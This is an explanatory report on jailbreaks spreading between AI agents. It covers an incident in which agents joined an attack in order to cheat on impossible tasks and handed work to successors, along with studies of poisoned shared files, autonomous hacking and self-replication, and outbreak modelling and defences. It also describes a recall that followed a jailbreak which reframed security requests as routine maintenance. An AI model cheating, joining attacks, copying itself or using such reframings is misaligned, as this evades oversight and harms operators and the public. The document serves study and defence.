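This wasn't a jailbreak, because nobody had written a prompt to get past the agents' safeguards. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity classifiers for the test. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they expected it to help the group cheat.

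The incident shows that almost every agent that encounters a harmful plan may join it, at least when the agents are very similar. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 90% figure probably overstates how readily an ordinary agent would join, since most of these agents were already using the board to look for ways to cheat. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board.

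The agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Stopping the first agent after the handoff would not have stopped the project.

In a separate incident, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction in which the agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. TechRadar reports that OpenAI called the incident "an instance of misalignment similar" to the Hugging Face attack. But agents on a shared site haven't necessarily learned about it from one another. Wu and colleagues point out that they could have found it independently or received the same information with their tasks.

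### Instructions that persist in memory and files

An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may save a harmful instruction in them and copy it into a document it writes days later. A colleague's assistant that reads the document can then do the same. For the instruction to keep spreading, each assistant has to save it, keep it accurate enough to work and reproduce it in something another assistant reads.

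*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested this in 36 simulated workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 assistants. The assistants had private memories and couldn't message one another, so the only link between them was the files their users shared. Each simulation started with one poisoned file.

| Model used by all the assistants | Share of assistants that adopted the planted goal | Share of runs that reached a fourth assistant in a chain |
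|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |

An assistant can adopt a planted goal without being jailbroken, because some of the goals were harmless, such as a false note that the user liked a particular soft drink. Others involved repeatedly running software the attacker chose. The averages combine both kinds, so they don't show how often the assistants adopted instructions they would normally refuse.

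Lack of exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. When an uninfected assistant read an infected file, it adopted the goal between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected assistants read were infected.

The researchers also ran larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files. In these, 53% of the infected assistants infected no others, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of the spread. In one run, a single file stayed infectious for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the assistant can pick up the instruction again from the next infected file.

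### Models that copy weights to new machines

To reproduce in its jailbroken state, a model would have to copy both its weights and the harmful instructions. It would also need access to the weights, a way into another machine, and enough computing power there to run the copy. For the spread to continue, the copy would have to be able to do the same.

In 2026, Palisade Research, a US non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested this by telling agents to break into a target machine and install a working copy of an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

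| Agent | Weights it copied | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |

The researchers deliberately made each target machine vulnerable, with one easy flaw and none of the usual defences. They gave the agent the target's address, but it had to find the flaw itself. The rates therefore don't show how often an agent would succeed against ordinary computers. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the real internet would be finding vulnerable machines with processors powerful enough to run a model.

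Claude's 81% success rate is also a poor guide to how well an outbreak could sustain itself, because the Qwen model it installs has to carry out the next attack and is much less capable. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked further targets, they succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to three others in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

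These results measure what models can do, not how likely they are to try it. Air and colleagues note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although the success rate it measured rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Ability has continued to rise. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in only 6% of runs.

### When an outbreak keeps growing

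A simple model from the study of infectious diseases helps explain when these chains grow. Suppose a compromised agent reaches c other agents before somebody stops it, and each of them yields with probability p. To yield, an agent has to accept the harmful instruction and become able to pass it on. The average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise is called the reproduction number, R:

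R = c × p

If c is 5 and p is 0.1, R is 0.5. The first agent compromises half an agent on average, those agents compromise another quarter between them, and so on. The average outbreak, including the first agent, is:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

If p rises to 0.4, R becomes 2. The average number of newly compromised agents then doubles at each step, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and the outbreak can keep growing until few uncompromised agents are left.

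Even then, an outbreak may end early by chance. It dies out if every chain started by the first agent dies out. If the number of agents that each one compromises follows a Poisson distribution, a standard description of random counts, then the chance of dying out, q, satisfies:

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 2, the solution is about 0.20, so roughly one outbreak in five still dies out.

A jailbreak can keep spreading if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average (R > 1). If each agent has five contacts, this happens when each contact has more than a 20% chance of being compromised. For a source that reaches 1,000 agents, the threshold is 0.1%. Training models to refuse harmful instructions may therefore protect a small team of agents but not the agents that read a very popular file.

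In the 30-assistant simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants infected early on each infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average, R, later fell below 1 as the number of uninfected assistants shrank. At the 9% success rate in Palisade's results, each copy would have to attack at least 12 equally vulnerable machines for R to exceed 1.

Real spread is less even than the Poisson calculation assumes. If most compromised agents infect no others and a few infect many, more outbreaks die out early, but those that reach a well-connected agent can grow very quickly. The model also treats contacts as separate encounters, so it fits the July incident poorly, because hundreds of agents there read the same board.

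### How defences reduce spread

Developers can reduce c by limiting how many agents a compromised agent reaches, or reduce p by making each contact less likely to yield. The following invented examples all start with five contacts and a 40% chance of yielding:

| Defence | c | p | R | Average outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 40% | 2 | Can keep growing |
| Isolation leaves each agent with one contact | 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 1.7 agents |
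| Operators shut the agent down after two contacts | 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 5 agents |
| Message checks stop three quarters of successful attacks | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 2 agents |
| Contacts use four different models, only one of them highly vulnerable | 5 | 14% | 0.69 | 3.2 agents |

**Isolation** works only if it covers every route between agents. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running agents in public evaluation software. In one, two supposedly separate agent environments could exchange information by default, while another blocked the same kind of connection. The July agents also communicated through a system that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. OpenAI has since said it will isolate its test environments and restrict their internet access, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

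Limits on outgoing connections would also have blocked the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which depended on an outside server. The researchers also tested a version without the server, but its instructions tended to degrade as assistants summarised and paraphrased them.

**Message checks** look for instructions that come from someone other than the user. In the same study, an existing classifier flagged every infected memory produced by the main attack, but it also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions (about 17%). A false-alarm rate that high would be very disruptive across all memories, but the researchers had chosen difficult examples. The detection rate may be lower against attackers who know about the classifier and design text to avoid it.

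Checking everything would take a lot of resources, so the researchers suggest screening the most widely shared files first. Because a few files cause much of the spread, this could prevent many infections with fewer checks.

**Early shutdown** reduces the number of contacts an agent can make. If an agent reaches one other agent an hour, stopping it after two hours instead of five cuts its contacts from five to two. Stopping them quickly matters even more when models copy themselves. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report that organisations typically took 10 days to detect an intrusion.

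Operators also have to remove whatever the agent leaves behind. If they stop an agent but leave its infected file in a shared folder, the file can still reach new readers. After the July incident, ending one agent's run would have left its messages on the board for others to use.

**A mix of models** helps if an attack that works on one usually fails on the others. In the table's example, the attack works 40% of the time on one model and 5% on each of the other three. If the agents' contacts were split evenly between only two models, one highly vulnerable and one resistant, R would be about 1.1 and the outbreak could still grow.

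The evidence for this defence is indirect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes a separate attack for each model, and the effort needed to develop them varied greatly. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs. The researchers stopped working on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant only about 20% of the time. They warn that this doesn't show Grok is immune, since Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage.

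However, every assistant in a given simulation used the same model, so the study didn't test a mixed group. Mixing models may do little to slow the spread if agents mostly communicate with others running the same model, because the jailbreak can still spread among them. Mixing also gives an attacker more models to try to jailbreak.

All of these defences have drawbacks. Blocking communication between agents stops them from collaborating, and checking messages takes time. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently made agents slower and more expensive to run. It also found that defences against self-spreading prompts were among the least researched. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes research on risks from interacting agents as largely exploratory.

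Developers may not need a very strict version of any one defence, because reductions in c and p multiply. If modest isolation cuts the number of contacts from five to three and message checks cut the chance of yielding from 40% to 20%, R falls from 2 to 0.6. The average outbreak would then involve 2.5 agents. But both measures have to cover the route the instructions take, and a filter on messages between agents does not stop instructions that arrive in a poisoned file opened by a user.

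## Could a spreading jailbreak lead to a catastrophe?

A spreading jailbreak could contribute to a catastrophe, but nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence of events. For biological weapons, spread would probably matter less than simpler routes to the same help, because an attacker can download a capable model and remove its refusals. Spread would matter most if only the newest closed models could give the decisive help, or if the whole attack took place on computers.

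### The scenario, link by link

In the biological version, an attacker breaks a weakly guarded model and uses it to break a stronger one. The attacker then keeps that access long enough to finish a project, gets correct help and does the physical work. The cyber version differs only in the last step, where the attacker breaks into real computers.

In this table, "demonstrated" means somebody has done it, at least in a test. "Plausible" means indirect evidence supports it, and "unsupported" means there is no good public evidence for it.

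| Link | Biological version | Cyber version |
|---|---|---|
| Break a weakly guarded model | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| Use it to break a stronger one | Demonstrated on older models, unsupported for the best current ones | Same |
| Keep the access long enough | Plausible | Plausible, and less time may be enough |
| Get correct help | Demonstrated on written tests, plausible for a whole project | Demonstrated |
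| Carry out the attack | Unsupported | Demonstrated on a small scale, unsupported for a catastrophe |

The first link, jailbreaking a model, is easy. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 at an estimated cost of $58, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that anyone could find some of the building blocks on public forums and code repositories in about 15 minutes. Some open-weight models resist jailbreak prompts better than Grok 4.5 did. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that public jailbreaks often made the Chinese model's answers less detailed. But that resistance offers little protection once people run the model themselves.

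The evidence for the second link is mostly out of date. In 2025, reasoning models could easily jailbreak DeepSeek-V3 but rarely succeeded against Claude 4 Sonnet. FAR.AI's automated search, which an attacker's model could presumably run too, failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI saw a similar pattern when it used software to search for prompt injection attacks tailored to each model. The closed US models withstood the most attempts, followed by GLM-5.2 and then the other open-weight models.

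However, even a strong model may depend heavily on one layer of defence. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asked the model for help evading the screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, so a user who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, as had every version with the full safeguards.

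The operator of the chikungunya platform returned to Claude within days of a ban. This makes lasting access plausible, but Claude's classifier still blocked the most dangerous requests. There is no public example of an attacker using a universal biology jailbreak on a leading closed model for months.

The fourth link has better support. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. But a model that answers most of the questions correctly can still mislead its user. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April, the model misread a scientific paper and kept defending its false conclusion until a tester pointed out the error, which a novice might never have noticed.

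A jailbreak helps an attacker least with the physical work of making a weapon. Access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly change how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks, and no AI company has publicly linked its models to a finished biological weapon. A jailbreak that spread to a thousand agents would give the attacker a thousand sources of similar advice, but no more laboratories or materials.

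### The weakest-model argument

An attacker doesn't need to break the best-guarded model if another one will help. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists refused by one model could "shop around" for another. FAR.AI's announcement describes a race between the attacker finding a vulnerable model and the attacker giving up, settling for something less severe or attracting the attention of security staff. FAR.AI concludes that everyone's security depends heavily on "the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models".

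It matters whether a model is at the frontier, because even a model with no safeguards is harmless if it can't provide useful information. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, explains that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat. Within that limit, the threat depends on how readily the model complies. Attackers are therefore limited by the most capable model they can get to help them, which may be neither the best model nor the easiest to jailbreak.

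This gives an attacker a reason to use a weak model against a stronger one, but only if the stronger one is much more useful. Otherwise, staying with the weak model is simpler.

### Why not just download a model?

Open-weight models are the most obvious alternative to a spreading jailbreak. Their developers can't monitor or ban people who run them privately, and the models' refusals are often weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in the tests for UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so the testers tried again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

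These models are also cheap to run. AISI put the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who is satisfied with such a model gains nothing by jailbreaking a closed one and would risk detection.

How satisfied an attacker would be with an open-weight model depends on how far such models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in general ability for the first part of 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. The lag in cybersecurity is longer.

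| Subject | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | About 3 months on average | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity and biology | "Only a few months" | SaferAI, reported by The Next Web |

The biology figure is the least precise, and AISI warns against using its cybersecurity results to judge other abilities. SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have since had several successors.

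Estimates of the lag also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train models on public questions, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

The lag between open-weight and closed models once offered more reassurance. In August 2025, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level for biological risk. Less than a year later, CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a successor to the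 GPT-5 model that OpenAI had treated as High. If GLM-5.2 is as good at biology as it is in general, anyone can already download abilities that OpenAI puts behind its strongest biology safeguards.

A lag of four to seven months is also short compared with the time a weapons project takes. A patient attacker could plan with today's open-weight model and switch to a better one when it appears. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, so its value depends on how well they prepare.

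Open release also lets companies run a model without sending their data to anyone, and lets outside researchers inspect it for flaws. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges these benefits but warns that open-weight models have less protection, give attackers an advantage and can't be recalled by their developers. The decision to release a model therefore matters more than any later defence against jailbreaks.

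### Are only the newest models dangerous enough?

One reply is that the most dangerous help may come only from the newest closed models. In that case, an attacker with an open-weight model would still have a reason to jailbreak one of them.

This reply is more convincing for some attackers than for others. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between lowering the barriers to existing biological abilities and raising "the ceiling of harm", which means helping sophisticated groups develop more advanced threats. A novice mostly needs explanations and troubleshooting, which older models can already provide. An expert team working on something new more likely needs the best model available. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up such a team's work.

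On SecureBio's written tests, however, the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, isn't far ahead of earlier ones. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test in April, already better than every expert who had taken it, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% about seven months later. SecureBio described the changes from earlier models as mixed and found no distinct step change. On two of its other tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight models lag by seven months in biology, as they may in cybersecurity, the best of them should be roughly as good as GPT-5.5 and score more than twice the experts' average.

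Written tests may miss the abilities that matter most to an expert team. SecureBio also asked agents to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers that described them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78% and 107%, depending on the task, and sometimes did better than the published tool. If open-weight models are much worse at long projects like these, the newest closed models could still make a large difference.

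Progress can also come in jumps. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023. Soon after such a jump, a model only a few months behind may be much less useful. So the reply could sometimes be right about biology, even though the latest tests don't show a jump there.

### How much access would spread add?

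Suppose an attacker already has a 60% chance of getting usable help, whether by downloading a model, jailbreaking one directly or asking a permissive one. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker tries to use one model to break another and succeeds 10% of the time. The chance of usable access becomes:

0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.64

Access rises from 60% to 64%. If everything after that stays the same, the chance of a successful attack rises by one fifteenth, for example from 0.06% to 0.064%.

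These figures are invented, and other assumptions give very different results:

| Access without spread | Success of spread in the remaining cases | Access with spread | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 64% | 1.07 times |
| 60% | 50% | 80% | 1.33 times |
| 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 50% | 52.5% | 10.5 times |

The increase is large when the attacker starts with little access, as would happen if only the newest closed models were useful and they resisted direct attacks. But safeguards that stop a human jailbreaker will usually stop a model that tries similar techniques, so a low figure in the first column makes a high one in the second less likely. The last row would require a model that finds attacks people can't, or a route around the safeguards that only other agents can use.

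The number of attackers also matters. If 1,000 people wanted this kind of help, a rise from 60% to 64% in the share who got it would mean 40 more people with help. A technique that spread publicly could reach people who would never have looked for one, though the developer would be more likely to notice it.

### Why the cyber version is closer to reality

A cyberattack needs no laboratory and can do its harm entirely inside computers, so an AI agent can carry it out itself, whereas in biology an agent can mostly only advise. Each compromised agent may therefore help with the attack, as happened in July 2026 when hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An attacker also learns within seconds whether code works, while it can take days to find out that an experiment with living cells has failed.

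Open-weight models can already do some of this work. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed them on a test of writing code to exploit flaws. In October, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

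The objection that attackers can simply download a model therefore applies here too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made this argument after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning about AI in June. Uren took the warning to mean that governments can no longer limit these abilities to well-intentioned users.

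Jailbreaking the best closed models would still give a hacker a considerable advantage, because those models were well ahead of open-weight ones this summer. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading US models completed 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The British and American testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Restricting the stronger models gives defenders time to repair flaws.

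A catastrophe would require much more than these results show. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and most computer break-ins don't kill anyone. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and a software company can send one repair to millions of computers. There is no equally fast remedy for a new biological virus, so a biological catastrophe could do more lasting harm, although a cyber catastrophe is more likely.

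### Urgent threat or distraction?

Most people who consider the danger urgent aren't worried about spread in particular. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, Casper and colleagues examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They note that leading developers and the British and American testing institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern, and they make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack might happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern because the risks cross borders. It recommends testing what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for misuse.

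Sceptics think worst-case scenarios attract too much attention. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, argues that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among its most important uses. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism. It warns that a major attack planned with AI could lead to heavy-handed regulation.

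Direct misuse has already begun. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), published on December 2, Antonia Juelich writes that Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and everyday operations. Juelich also worked on the Belfer Center study, so it is possible to be concerned about both kinds of misuse.

History supports the sceptics' view that terrorists usually choose cheap, accessible methods. It is a less reliable guide to the future, because AI could make some sophisticated methods cheap and accessible too. A biological attack that depends on a spreading jailbreak is still a poor scenario to plan around, because it requires every step of a direct attack plus a successful jailbreak of a stronger model. Stronger safeguards on the weakest capable models, more caution about releasing weights and better screening of DNA orders would protect against both kinds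 of attack. A cyberattack that spreads between AI agents deserves more specific attention, because limits on how agents communicate could contain it even after the first agent has joined.

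## What happens when a serious jailbreak is found?

When somebody finds a serious jailbreak, the developer usually retrains its classifiers to block it, and the public may never hear about it. Companies and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, warn every affected developer or decide when to withdraw a model. In June 2026, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 with an export-control order, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. That case concerned cybersecurity, not biology, but it is the clearest public example of a government acting on a jailbreak.

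### From release to recall in three days

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. In the month before, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It had also told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

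Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model that week. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the model refused when the researchers asked it to look for security problems in some code, but did much the same work when they presented the job as routine maintenance. They then turned the model's repairs into test scripts by hand. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to find a program's weak points.

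*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding and that the government learned of it partly by chance. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

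At about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as customers abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone, though its older models stayed online.

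Anthropic could hardly have fixed the problem in 90 minutes, since deploying a retrained classifier can take days. The only way to meet the deadline was to withdraw the models.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter contained no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Fuller reasons come from later statements and unnamed officials.

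Sources told Axios that the Amazon researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One official said other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos. The US law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter's legal basis included an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

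Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic's side says it was given a sudden deadline with no explanation. Both accounts could be partly true, since an official said the two sides had already talked for hours that morning, and Anthropic was arguing that the jailbreak was minor.

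Trust was low before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

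In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, does such evaluations, and confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order.

### Did weaker models make the recall pointless?

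Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws in the code as Fable 5 had. Because a Chinese model could also find them, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this ability from the countries that the order was meant to guard against. Anthropic also argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no developer could release a new model. But it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

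Many security specialists agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and concluded that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model less useful to defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving.

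Other critics attacked the policy's logic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "simply cartoonish". Ball pointed out that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while barring the British from using American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, said the order would encourage Chinese-born researchers to leave US companies.

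Anthropic also drew criticism for promoting Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a government would eventually believe such claims, and said the company "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand".

Anthropic has the better case on the technical question. It relied on its own tests and chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but the letter's signatories made the same comparison with other models, and officials didn't cite any ability that weaker models lacked. Girnus has a point about how the dispute started. After months of warnings from Anthropic itself, officials had reason to take any gap in Fable 5's safeguards seriously until they knew how small it was.

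### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. On June 26, Lutnick let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

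Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

It came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The company says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, so Moussouris was right that stopping the technique would make the model less useful to defenders, though wrong that nobody could stop it.

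Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the order is harder to justify, because Kessler named CAISI as the office that assesses these risks. The agreement may have depended at least as much on Anthropic's promises as on the new classifier. The company offered the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, staff for joint research, and advance copies of its threat reports.

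### A new use of export law

Congress did not design export controls for recalling AI services. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally wasn't one. A bill to give the department power over remote use was still before Congress. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

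One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick, raised questions about what this use of the powers meant for the rest of the AI industry. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

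An executive order of June 2 tells federal agencies to set up a voluntary alternative, in which developers can share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked whether the government could make an unwilling company take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". A developer that skips the voluntary scheme therefore risks an order like the one Anthropic received. One person described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI also went through government reviews of a new model that summer and called them unsustainable.

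### A scale for how serious a jailbreak is

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, which are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The level depends on scores for four qualities, which Anthropic calls axes:

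| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks the same technique works on | A single software flaw | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
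| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | Already public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. In one of the draft's examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. In another, a demonstration of a common website flaw taken from ordinary tutorials rates CJS-0, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

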